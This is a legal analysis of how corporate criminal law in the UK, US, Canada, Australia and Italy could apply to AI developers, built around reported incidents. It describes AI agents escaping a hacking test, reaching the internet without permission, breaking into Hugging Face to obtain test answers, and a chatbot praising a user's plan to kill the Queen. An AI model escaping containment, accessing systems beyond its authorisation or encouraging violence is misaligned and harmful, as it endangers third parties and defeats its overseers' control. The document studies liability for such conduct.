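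Section 250 has no defence for a company with good procedures, and the crime need not relate to the business, benefit the company or require intent. The lawyer Francis Bond made these four points at a seminar summarised in Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026). Because the company need not benefit, the UK rule is stricter in one respect than respondeat superior, the US rule. If a senior manager steals the company's money, the company could in theory be guilty of fraud even though it is the victim, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). US law is stricter in another respect, because a junior employee's crime is enough to make the company liable.

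In practice, a company's main protection is the prosecutor's discretion. Prosecutors must be satisfied that prosecution is in the public interest, and Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that an effective compliance programme counts against charging. The offence must also be one that a court can punish with a fine. Because Parliament did not extend the list of offences that a deferred prosecution agreement can cover, prosecutors will often have to choose between taking a company to trial and not charging it.

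Nobody yet knows how courts will interpret the new terms. According to Osborne Clarke, prosecutors had brought no cases under the senior manager test as of 20 July 2026, although it had applied to economic crimes for two and a half years. Lawyers at the Red Lion Chambers seminar, including a speaker from the SFO, did not expect a wave of prosecutions. They thought proving who was a senior manager would probably take as much evidence as identifying a directing mind.

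### Who would count at an AI developer

A head of safety testing would probably qualify as a senior manager. Testing is important to the whole business if a developer will not release a model until it has passed, and the job resembles the strategic compliance roles in the explanatory notes. The case is strongest if this person decides which tests to run and has a significant say in whether a model is released. It is weaker if they only supervise the staff who run tests that others designed.

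The chief of security, unlike a deputy who looks after one office's laptops, is also likely to be a senior manager, because protecting models, staff and computers affects nearly everything the developer does.

The title "research lead" can cover very different jobs. A lead who directs the training of the main model, with hundreds of staff and much of the company's computing power, plausibly manages a substantial part of the company's activities, but one who leads five people on a side project almost certainly does not.

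An engineer who runs an evaluation would normally fall outside the definition, because starting a test, even a very dangerous one, is different from organising a substantial part of the company's work. But the definition depends on what people do, not on their titles, so an engineer who in practice designed the whole evaluation programme, and whose advice the executives routinely followed, might count. To prove this, a prosecutor would need organisation charts, meeting records and release approvals, much like the records Florida demanded from OpenAI.

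### What the reform did not change

Medcroft and Sagan point out that under the identification doctrine, a company could be guilty only if an individual was. Section 250 widens the group of people whose guilt can be attributed to the company, but one of them must still commit the whole offence, including its mental element. If a senior manager tells a model to break into a competitor's network, both the manager and the company commit a hacking offence. But if the manager approves what looks like a safe test and the model breaks out on its own, the manager has not intended any unauthorised access, so there is no offence to attribute to the company.

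Section 250 also does not let a court add together what several people knew, which the US doctrine of collective knowledge sometimes allows. Suppose the head of testing, the security chief and the research lead each know one of the facts that together make a hacking test dangerous. All three may be senior managers, but if none of them knows enough to be guilty, the company is not guilty through them.

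The Law Commission had heard two proposals that might have filled this gap, but section 250 adopts neither. The Fraud Lawyers Association wanted courts to combine facts that the company could reasonably be expected to know. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, suggested inferring a company's intentions from its policies, procedures and processes. Bant's approach suits an AI developer better, because a release process that routinely ignored failed tests could be evidence of fault even if no single manager was to blame.

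### When someone dies

For deaths, the UK already has an offence that does not depend on one guilty person. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The manslaughter case against the operator collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any directing mind had been grossly negligent. Parliament eventually responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. ("Corporate homicide" is the Scottish name for the offence.)

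The 2007 Act is concerned with how an organisation managed or organised its activities. For an AI-related death, a prosecutor would have to prove four things:

- The developer owed the victim a duty of care under the law of negligence, for example as a supplier of goods or services.
- It breached that duty grossly, meaning that its conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it.
- The way it managed or organised its activities caused the death.
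- The way senior management ran those activities was a substantial element in the breach.

O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) traces the definition of a senior manager in section 250 to the 2007 Act, so largely the same people count as senior managers under both. But the 2007 Act lets the jury consider their failings together. If the security chief, head of testing and research lead in the earlier example had each made a modest mistake, the jury could still find that together they had organised the test in a grossly negligent way. Jurors must consider any breach of health and safety law, and may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the company encouraged the breach.

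The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg would have suited this offence well if it had happened in Britain. The Arizona prosecutor reportedly could find no guilty employee, but US accident investigators found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately and supervised its test drivers poorly, which is evidence about how the company was organised. A British prosecutor would still have to prove that these failings were gross and that senior management was substantially responsible for them.

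It would be much harder to prosecute a developer for a killing by someone who had used its chatbot. The developer would probably dispute that it owed a duty of care to a stranger attacked by one of its users. It would also argue that the user caused the death, because English criminal law usually treats another person's free and deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation. Suicides raise similar problems, although a duty of care is easier to argue because the victim is the developer's own customer.

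A convicted company faces an unlimited fine. The court can also order it to correct the faults in its safety policies and systems that led to the death, much as prosecutors seek to do in a settlement. Small firms have again been easier to prosecute. The first company convicted, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical, a small engineering business whose employee died when a trench collapsed. The Act covers only deaths, so it could not apply to an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, in which nobody was hurt. The harm that caused the death must also have been suffered in the UK or a few closely connected places, such as British ships.

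### Canada's senior officer rule

Canada changed its law after an explosion at the Westray coal mine killed 26 miners in 1992. Its Criminal Code defines a "senior officer" as someone who plays an important role in setting an organisation's policies or manages an important aspect of its activities. A company's directors, chief executive and chief financial officer always count as senior officers, so the company cannot use the argument that succeeded for Barclays.

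Section 22.2 covers offences that require intent or knowledge. A senior officer must intend at least partly to benefit the organisation, as in US law. The organisation is guilty if that officer takes part in the offence, directs others to carry out the act, or knows that someone in the organisation is committing it and fails to take all reasonable steps to stop them. The last of these could apply to an AI developer if its research director learned that staff were deliberately using a model to hack other companies and let them continue.

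For crimes of negligence, section 22.1 of Canada's Criminal Code lets the court combine the conduct of several employees, none of whom would be guilty alone. The prosecutor must also show that the responsible senior officer, or the senior officers together, departed markedly from the standard of care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence. Canada therefore applies an approach to all crimes of negligence that the UK reserves for deaths. But a Canadian prosecutor would still need a suitable negligence offence to charge, and hacking offences generally require intent.

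## Failure-to-prevent offences

Under respondeat superior and the senior manager rule, a company is guilty because someone who works for it is. A failure-to-prevent offence punishes the company for not doing enough to prevent a crime that someone acting for it committed. The UK Parliament created the first such offence for bribery in 2010, then added others for tax evasion in 2017 and fraud in 2023. None of them covers harm that an AI system causes on its own. In August 2026 Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who writes on liability for advanced AI, used the fraud offence as a template for a proposed offence that would.

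### How the three offences work

Suppose a British engineering company hires a local agent to help it win a contract abroad, and the agent bribes an official. Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, makes the company guilty if three things are true:

- The agent is "associated" with the company, which usually means performing services for it.
- The agent committed bribery. The prosecutor has to prove this but need not have prosecuted the agent.
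- The agent meant to win or keep business for the company, or to gain it some advantage in business.

The Crown Prosecution Service explains that the offence does not depend on fault by senior management, so a company can be guilty even if nobody at head office knew about the bribe. The company's only defence is to show that it more likely than not had "adequate procedures" for preventing bribery.

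The Criminal Finances Act 2017 applies the same structure to tax evasion, with one offence for UK tax and another for foreign tax. A taxpayer must have evaded tax, and someone associated with the company must have deliberately helped. An accountancy firm could be guilty if one of its accountants helped a client hide income, even if the firm gained nothing. The firm has a defence if its procedures were "reasonable". Mayer Brown (2025) notes that, in limited circumstances, a company can instead prove that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any procedures.

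Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* has made failure to prevent fraud an offence since 1 September 2025. The offence applies only if the associated person intended to benefit the company, or a client they serve on its behalf. The company has the same two defences as for tax evasion.

The bribery and tax offences apply to companies and partnerships of every size (Latham & Watkins, *Comparison of UK "Failure to Prevent" Offences*, 2024). Only a large organisation can commit the fraud offence, meaning one that met at least two of three conditions in the financial year before the fraud: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. An AI start-up that had raised £500 million but had 60 employees and no sales would meet only the balance-sheet condition, so it could not commit the offence. Ministers can change or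 remove the size threshold without a new Act.

The offences also differ in how far they reach abroad. A foreign company that does business in the UK can commit the bribery offence even if the bribery took place entirely abroad. The fraud offence requires some UK link, such as victims in the country, according to Slaughter and May's *Countdown to Compliance*.

### What counts as reasonable procedures

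Official guidance on both bribery and fraud is based on six principles. Senior managers should be committed to preventing the crime. The company should assess its risks regularly, adopt procedures in proportion to them, check the people who act for it, train its staff, and keep reviewing whether the procedures work. ICAEW's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) suggests that a multinational bank might need automated monitoring and several layers of approval, whereas a mid-sized accountancy firm could rely on client checks and periodic audits.

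Following the principles does not guarantee an acquittal. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Guidance on Evaluating a Corporate Compliance Programme* (November 2025) states that no set of answers entitles a company to a finding that its programme is effective. Investigators look for evidence that staff follow the policies. An isolated failure does not prove that the procedures were inadequate, but the SFO will ask whether the company had checks against people bypassing them. For example, if a rule requires two people to approve a payment, the company should also audit whether both did.

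The companies that the SFO has pursued for failing to prevent bribery had policies. A&O Shearman's *UK SFO new corporate compliance guidance* observes that in every case people had sidestepped the policies or nobody had enforced them. These cases are weak evidence of how well policies work in general, because companies that prevented bribery would not appear among them.

### The record so far

By early December 2026, courts had convicted at least seven companies of failing to prevent bribery, and at least eight had settled through DPAs. That is about one company a year since the offence took effect in 2011.

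Six of the seven convicted companies pleaded guilty. Sweett Group, a construction consultancy, was fined £1.4 million in 2016, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *2020-040*, a set of answers about Bribery Act cases. *Enforcement trends* records a fine of about £47.2 million for the oil services company Petrofac, which admitted seven counts in 2021. It also lists fines of between £70,000 and £500,000 for WABGS, Triton and Electron in a case involving an employee of Coca-Cola's UK bottling subsidiary. Glencore Energy UK admitted two counts of failing to prevent bribery in 2022, along with five counts of bribery itself. According to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025* (2025), those five counts suggest that senior people had been actively involved.

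The seventh company, Skansen Interiors, is the only one that has asked a jury to find its procedures adequate. Skansen was a refurbishment contractor with about 30 employees and had been dormant since 2014, according to Katten's *First Convictions for Corporate Bribery Target Construction and Property* (2018). It had no specific anti-bribery policy. *DPA tracker* reports that it relied on a general ethics policy, office posters reminding staff of that policy, and a rule that significant payments needed two signatures. The jury convicted Skansen in February 2018, and the judge gave it an absolute discharge, a conviction with no punishment. The next test may come in June 2027, when a broker accused of failing to prevent bribes to officials in Ecuador is due to stand trial, according to MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*.

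The companies that settled include Standard Bank, Rolls-Royce and Airbus. The latest is Ultra Electronics, a defence supplier, whose deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) a judge approved on 1 May 2026. Warlow, in *SFO announces deferred prosecution agreement with Ultra Electronics*, counts it as the Serious Fraud Office's (SFO's) thirteenth DPA for any offence. Ultra agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, and to report each year for three years on whether its compliance programme was working, according to the SFO's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*. The investigation began in 2018. The SFO withdrew from negotiations at one point and resumed them only after the company's ownership and leadership had changed.

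The tax offences have led to one charging decision. In August 2025, almost eight years after the offences took effect, HMRC, the UK tax authority, charged the accountancy firm Bennett Verby over an alleged fraud involving research tax credits, as Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025) reports. The trial should begin in September 2027. At the end of 2025, HMRC had 11 live investigations, was reviewing 32 more possible cases and had rejected 126, according to Ross Martin's *Corporate criminal offences six monthly update*.

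Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) found no publicised cases in the fraud offence's first year. This is unsurprising, since large investigations take years and the offence does not cover earlier conduct. But Clifford Chance also expects prosecutors to find the senior manager rule easier to use in many cases, because they need not show that anyone meant to benefit the company. A failure-to-prevent charge would still appeal to both sides because the law allows a DPA for it.

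HMRC says it does not judge the tax offences by investigations alone, because the offences were meant to make companies improve their procedures. Companies may well have done so. But the number of cases would also be low if prosecutors had lacked the time or evidence to pursue them, so it cannot show whether companies improved.

### Why the offences do not reach an AI system

Section 199 requires an associated "person" who commits fraud and intends someone to benefit. An AI agent that sends out a company's invoices performs services on the company's behalf in the ordinary sense of the words, but Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that under current law it has neither legal personhood nor a guilty mind. If the agent invents a charge and no human meant it to, there is no fraud, so the company cannot be liable for failing to prevent one.

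A further obstacle is that the three offences cover only bribery, tax evasion and fraud, not hacking or violence. Ministers can extend the list of fraud offences by regulations, but only to offences of dishonesty, offences similar to those already on it, and certain money-laundering offences. Unauthorised access to a computer almost certainly fits none of these categories, so Parliament would need to pass a new Act to cover it.

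Failure-to-prevent offences cover the conduct of people at AI companies just as they do at other companies. If a sales director at a large developer tries to win a contract by telling the customer that a model passed a safety test the director knows it failed, the company could be guilty of failing to prevent fraud, almost regardless of what the model later does.

### Slabe's proposal

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes an offence that would not require proof that any individual was guilty. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a developer could not avoid liability by using a dangerous model only internally. The company would have a defence if it proved that it had taken reasonable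 precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

Slabe prefers this to Diamantis's idea of treating an algorithm as an employee, because the trial would focus mainly on the company's safeguards and the prosecutor would not need to prove a pattern of harmful conduct. The prosecutor also would not have to fit a model's behaviour into a crime that Parliament or Congress wrote with humans in mind.

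#### Causation and the harm threshold

Causation would be fairly easy to prove in the Hugging Face case. Slabe cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that around 700 agents took part in the attack. A prosecutor would have to establish only that the agents were OpenAI's systems and that together they caused the harm, not what each one did or was trying to do.

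Setting the harm threshold would be harder. Arnold and Llerena described limited monetary loss and no injuries, so a threshold based on deaths or large sums would exclude the incident that prompted the proposal. Slabe does not suggest a figure. A legislature could solve this problem by treating serious unauthorised access as harm in itself. Even then, the offence would not cover a model that escapes but does no damage before its developer stops it, although Slabe asks how many near misses society will tolerate.

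Cases where a chatbot's user commits the crime are harder, and Slabe's wording on them is inconsistent. The first element requires that the system "caused" the harm, but the defence also mentions assistance and encouragement, and Slabe later writes that the system need only have "materially contributed". The difference could decide a case like the Florida State University shooting. English courts would usually say that the gunman caused the deaths, whatever a chatbot had told him, but a jury might find that detailed advice materially contributed to them.

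Encouragement would need a careful definition. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied that it was impressed and that the plan was wise. Police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. When a person is on trial for encouraging a crime, very little can count as encouragement under English law. The Court of Appeal suggested in *R v Giannetto* that saying "oh goody" to a man who announces that he will kill his wife could be enough. If courts applied that test to chatbots, many replies that agree with the user by default would satisfy it, and the company's liability would then depend almost entirely on its defence.

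#### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Slabe counts public release as deployment, so the original developer could be guilty if someone used the model to cause serious harm. By then the developer could not monitor the model, correct it or switch it off. The court would therefore have to focus on what happened before release, such as how well the developer tested the model and whether it knew how easily others could remove its safeguards. In some cases the only reasonable precaution might have been to keep the weights private.

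A company that downloads such a model, strips out its safeguards and connects it to the internet may deserve more blame than the original developer. But the offence would not cover that company if it had deployed the system without developing it. A court might hold that retraining a model counts as developing it, but would find it harder to hold that changing only the instructions does. The statute would work better if it covered anyone who develops or deploys a system and based each defendant's liability on the risks it could control.

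#### The reversed burden of proof

Slabe describes the offence as negligence with the burden of proof reversed, and argues that the reversal is justified because the company has the evidence. This is a good reason to reverse the burden for AI developers. A developer knows which tests it ran, what they showed and who decided to continue, while an outsider may need months and expert help to reconstruct one incident. A developer that expected to have to prove it had taken care would also have a reason to keep thorough records.

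The drawback is that a jury could convict a company while unsure whether it had been careless. UK law already allows this for the three existing offences. In the United States, the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but the Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that a state may require a defendant to prove a defence. Congress could probably do the same for AI, but a developer would argue that carelessness is the essence of this crime and that Congress had merely relabelled an element as a defence.

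The reversal would also be of limited help to prosecutors. The SFO considers how likely the defence is to succeed before it charges a company, so it would still have to investigate the safeguards in detail.

#### Who decides what is reasonable

A jury would decide whether the precautions were reasonable, with little to guide it. Even for bribery, only one jury in fifteen years has considered whether a company's procedures were adequate, and the company was tiny. AI developers themselves are still working out how to contain a model during a hacking test.

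Common practice would be a poor standard, because developers can make the same mistake. Slabe notes that Anthropic's three intrusions also came from test environments that were not sealed off because of a misunderstanding. OpenAI could have argued that its precautions were no worse than its competitors'. Civil courts have rejected this kind of argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not supplying working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, although most of the industry did not supply them. A jury could also reject the argument, but a developer deserves some warning before a court calls its conduct criminal.

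Official guidance could provide that warning. The 2023 Act requires the government to publish guidance on preventing fraud, and the Home Office did so in November 2024, about ten months before the offence took effect. Guidance on AI might be out of date after ten months, but it could still set minimum precautions that are likely to remain necessary, such as having someone independent confirm that a test environment is sealed, watching the model during the test, and being able to stop it quickly.

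Slabe believes a responsible developer would have little to worry about. This is too confident while nobody knows what a jury would expect of it, though a developer that had followed clear guidance would be much safer.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would be guilty whenever its system caused serious harm, so the court would need to decide only whether the system caused the harm, not whether the developer took reasonable precautions. Krook favours strict liability offences for developers where the harm is public or systemic, to help close the gap that remains when nobody is at fault.

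Slabe accepts strict liability in civil law, where the aim is to compensate victims, and has some sympathy for Gabriel Weil's argument that developers of the most advanced AI should be strictly liable for the harm they cause, as keepers of wild animals are. Slabe would also accept it for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline, but thinks it would go too far for serious crimes. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the moral force of a conviction and might deter useful work. US courts generally allow strict criminal liability only for regulatory offences with modest penalties.

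The objection is convincing for an offence meant to condemn the company. It is weaker if the penalty is a moderate fine, but a civil or regulatory rule could then achieve much the same result. Slabe's defence does leave one gap that strict liability would close. If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its model still kills someone, nobody will be guilty of the new offence.

### Other ways to define the company's fault

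Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a prosecutor prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness through its "corporate culture". The prosecutor can show that the culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to create one that required people to obey the law. This rule would work well against a developer that routinely released models after they had failed safety tests. But an employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the physical act, so the rule does not cover an AI system acting alone. A legislature could combine it with the first part of Slabe's offence. The AI system's conduct would then count as the physical act, and the prosecutor would have to prove a bad culture, which would avoid reversing the burden of proof.

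US law offers two partial precedents. One is the federal crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was at the centre of TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. The prosecutor does not have to show that any employee laundered money. A similar offence for AI could punish a developer that knowingly ran hacking tests without the controls the law required, even if no model escaped. It would cover the near misses that Slabe's offence leaves out. A statute or regulator would first have to specify the controls, and the offence would not reach a developer that was merely careless.

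The other precedent concerns individual executives. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain after rodents contaminated food in a warehouse. Both men could be convicted without having taken part in the offence or known of it, because each had the authority to prevent it. Park, who was fined $250, had received a warning from the Food and Drug Administration and left the problem to subordinates.

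Slabe cites these cases to show that American law can already separate the harmful act from the question of who should have prevented it. They support the reversed burden less well, because although an executive who claims to have been powerless must produce some evidence, the government must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive could have prevented the violation. The cases also arose under food and drug law, so Congress would have to create a similar duty for AI company executives. Penalties could be far heavier than Park's fine. Under Australian workplace manslaughter offences, which Slabe previously worked on, an officer whose negligence causes a death can face up to 25 years in prison.

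Italy has considered making a failure to adopt AI safeguards an offence in itself. Its Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October that year, gave the government twelve months to draft offences for people who intentionally or negligently fail to adopt or update safety measures when they produce, distribute or professionally use AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state, but nobody has to be hurt. The law also required the government to consider how much control the accused actually had over the system. An offence like this could apply to an unsafe test of a model that might attack a hospital or a power grid. It would probably not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the models were trying to get the answers to a test.

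## The three routes applied to AI incidents

Slabe's offence is a proposal, so a prosecutor who wants to charge an AI developer today has to use an existing offence. Respondeat superior and the senior manager rule both require a person who committed the whole offence. A failure-to-prevent charge requires a person who committed bribery, tax evasion or fraud. Whether such a person exists depends heavily on whether the incident is a break-in during a test, a second break-in after a warning, a killing by a chatbot's user or a false report to a regulator.

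### A test that breaks into another company

Suppose a developer wants to measure how well its models can hack. The head of testing approves the plan, and an engineer switches off the filters that normally block hacking and starts the run. Both believe the test environment is sealed, but the models escape, break into another company and copy its data, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face.

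A US prosecutor would turn first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030. Four of its offences might fit:

- Under (a)(2), it is a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed the access one has, and so obtain information.
- Under (a)(5)(A), it is a crime to knowingly send a program, code or command and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation.
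- Under (a)(5)(B), it is a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and so recklessly cause damage.
- Under (a)(5)(C), it is a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and so cause damage and loss, even by accident.

Three of these require intentional access, and (a)(5)(A) requires intentional damage. The engineer in the example intended neither, because the models were supposed to attack practice targets inside the test. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). An engineer who thinks the models cannot reach the internet does not know that they are accessing anyone's computer. No employee has committed the offence, so the company cannot be held liable for it under respondeat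 superior.

#### Whether switching off safeguards was reckless

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests a possible way around this, since (a)(5)(B) already has a recklessness standard. It argues that a developer may be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it deliberately disables the safeguards on a very capable model, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it even a restricted link to the outside world.

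Recklessness in (a)(5)(B) concerns the damage, but the access must still be intentional. The offence therefore covers a hacker who deliberately enters a hospital's network to look around and carelessly crashes it, but not an engineer who was careless about whether any access would happen at all. The offence in (a)(5)(C) requires no fault about the damage, but it also requires intentional access, so it does not cover the engineer either.

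Whether there was damage could also be disputed. The Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, so copying test answers without changing the originals may not count, though altering logs or planting code probably would.

It is also not obvious that OpenAI was reckless. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, says the models still had much of the training meant to stop them misbehaving (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Ramifications of the OpenAI-Hugging Face Postmortems*). OpenAI had removed one layer of protection and was relying on the others, including the sealed environment. A jury might call that careless without finding that anyone consciously ignored a serious risk.

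Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He had not wanted to crash them, and he did not direct the program after releasing it. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the version of the Act then in force required him to intend only the access, not the damage. The case would help a prosecutor answer the defence that software spread on its own and did more harm than expected. But Morris had designed his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, whereas the engineer designed a test that was supposed to stay inside the developer's systems.

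Their other example, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same weakness. It was a civil suit over a software update that damaged systems in customers' cars, and Porsche sent the update intentionally.

A prosecutor could not establish guilty intent by arguing that the engineer meant the models to break into computers and they merely broke into the wrong ones. Criminal law does sometimes transfer intent from one target to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murdering the second. But shooting at the first person was already a crime, while attacking the developer's own practice targets was lawful.

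#### Ohm's comparison and Bailey's doubts

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the OpenAI incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

He is right about the acts, but replacing the AI with a human also adds a human mind, which the prosecution lacks. The comparison can be hard to make even for the acts. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* observes that AI agents can do things people would find very hard to do, so judges and jurors might struggle to work out how the law would treat a human who did the same.

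Ohm told senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of existing hacking laws in some cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Even that rule would probably not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

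Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson more bluntly that he would not be looking at a charge under the Act as it stands. His opinion deserves a lot of weight because he knows how the department chooses its cases and the wording of the statute supports him.

#### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the Act against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues think the order and the incidents together expose developers to risks they did not face a few months earlier.

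The order may well make an investigation more likely, because a president can tell prosecutors which cases to pursue. But it cannot make a conviction easier, because a president cannot remove an element from a crime that Congress defined. The word "illegally" also means that prosecutors must still prove the offence. One of the order's examples is using AI agents to take data that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. That fits a person who steals data with an AI tool much better than a developer whose test went wrong.

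#### The same test in Britain

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who makes a computer do something, intending to access a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that this intent appears to be missing and that the Act may not cover a developer that was merely negligent or reckless.

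The person need not intend to target any particular computer. A head of testing who wants the models to break into something may therefore have the required intention, even while believing that the developer is entitled to attack every target. The offences in section 3 (impairing a computer) and section 3ZA (serious damage to things such as human welfare or national security) can be committed recklessly. As in the American statute, the recklessness concerns the harm, and the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

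The head of testing is probably a senior manager, but has committed no crime that a court could attribute to the company. The failure-to-prevent offences do not cover hacking. A conviction is therefore unlikely in either country.

#### What could change the result

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to amend the American statute, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Mills (2026) summarises its terms in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. Someone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss would be liable. A developer would also be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The rule for developers would cover the test in the example, because carelessness would be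 enough.

A civil case may sooner settle a narrower question that prosecutors would also need answered, which is whether a developer "accesses" a computer when its model does. On 29 September, Liu reports, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

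### When it happens again after a warning

Suppose the developer runs a similar test three months later and the models break into a second company. The head of testing has read the report on the first break-in, so can no longer say that nobody imagined it.

Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, told Johnson that only the first developer to have such an incident could plead ignorance. He thought that by the second, third or fourth incident, it would be hard to argue that the developer was not at least "knowing". Mishcon de Reya also expects the next organisation to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

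A warning makes recklessness easier to prove. But a developer who knows that models can escape doesn't necessarily know that they will escape from this test, especially if it has fixed the flaw they used last time. Even that knowledge may not be enough, because in 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the access offence to punish people who clearly meant to enter someone else's computer.

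The number of agents gives a prosecutor a better argument. Chris Painter, president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. If each had a one in a thousand chance of escaping, independently of the others, the probability of at least one escape would be above 99.99 per cent. A manager who knew those odds could hardly call the escape an accident. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the manager knew the odds and expected escaped agents to enter other people's computers.

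English law is somewhat more helpful here. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, a jury may find that someone intended a result if it was virtually certain and they knew it was. If a court applied the same reasoning to hacking, a senior manager who reran the test with the hole still open, knowing that the agents would almost certainly use it to attack outsiders, could be guilty under section 1. The company would then be guilty too. Under the US doctrine of wilful blindness, a manager who strongly suspected that the hole was open and deliberately avoided checking might be treated as having known about it. The prosecutor would still have to persuade the court that this knowledge amounts to intention.

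The Hugging Face intrusion partly repeated earlier misbehaviour. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports OpenAI's account that, in late May, its staff saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says that nobody understood the implications at the time, and it resumed hacking tests in July after rebuilding the affected service. Senator Hawley called it reckless to continue.

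The rebuilding helps OpenAI because it suggests that people thought they had fixed the problem. Salib mentions speculation that the employee who found the message board had seen only one agent posting on it. A letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal, reproduced by Capitol Releases, is less helpful to OpenAI. It cites a *Time* report in which an OpenAI staff member said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Frequent small escapes could mean that people knew the danger and carried on, or that they had become so used to escapes that they no longer saw a danger. A prosecutor would need messages from the time to show which was true.

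The prosecutor would have better options if the second escape killed someone, for example if the models disabled a hospital's systems and a patient died. Involuntary manslaughter generally requires recklessness or gross negligence, not an intent to access the hospital's computers. A careless decision that might not be a crime if the models only stole data could therefore be a serious crime if a patient died.

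Even then, the standard would be hard to meet. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two cases about ignored dangers. In *People v. Knoller*, a California jury convicted a woman of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had received repeated warnings, and there had been about thirty earlier incidents. In *State v. Ford Motor Company*, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, arguing that executives had known about the design flaw and put cost first. The jury acquitted the company. A developer that ignored many specific warnings would be more like Knoller, while one that knew only of a general risk would probably do at least as well as Ford.

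### A chatbot's user who kills

The third developer runs a public chatbot. A user planning a shooting asks it practical questions, it answers, and he kills people. Florida is investigating OpenAI over similar allegations.

To convict OpenAI as a principal, meaning someone who aided, abetted or counselled the crime, prosecutors would have to prove under the state's standard jury instructions that OpenAI consciously intended the crime to be committed. They would also have to prove that the company did or said something that was meant to help or encourage the other person to commit the crime, and that actually did.

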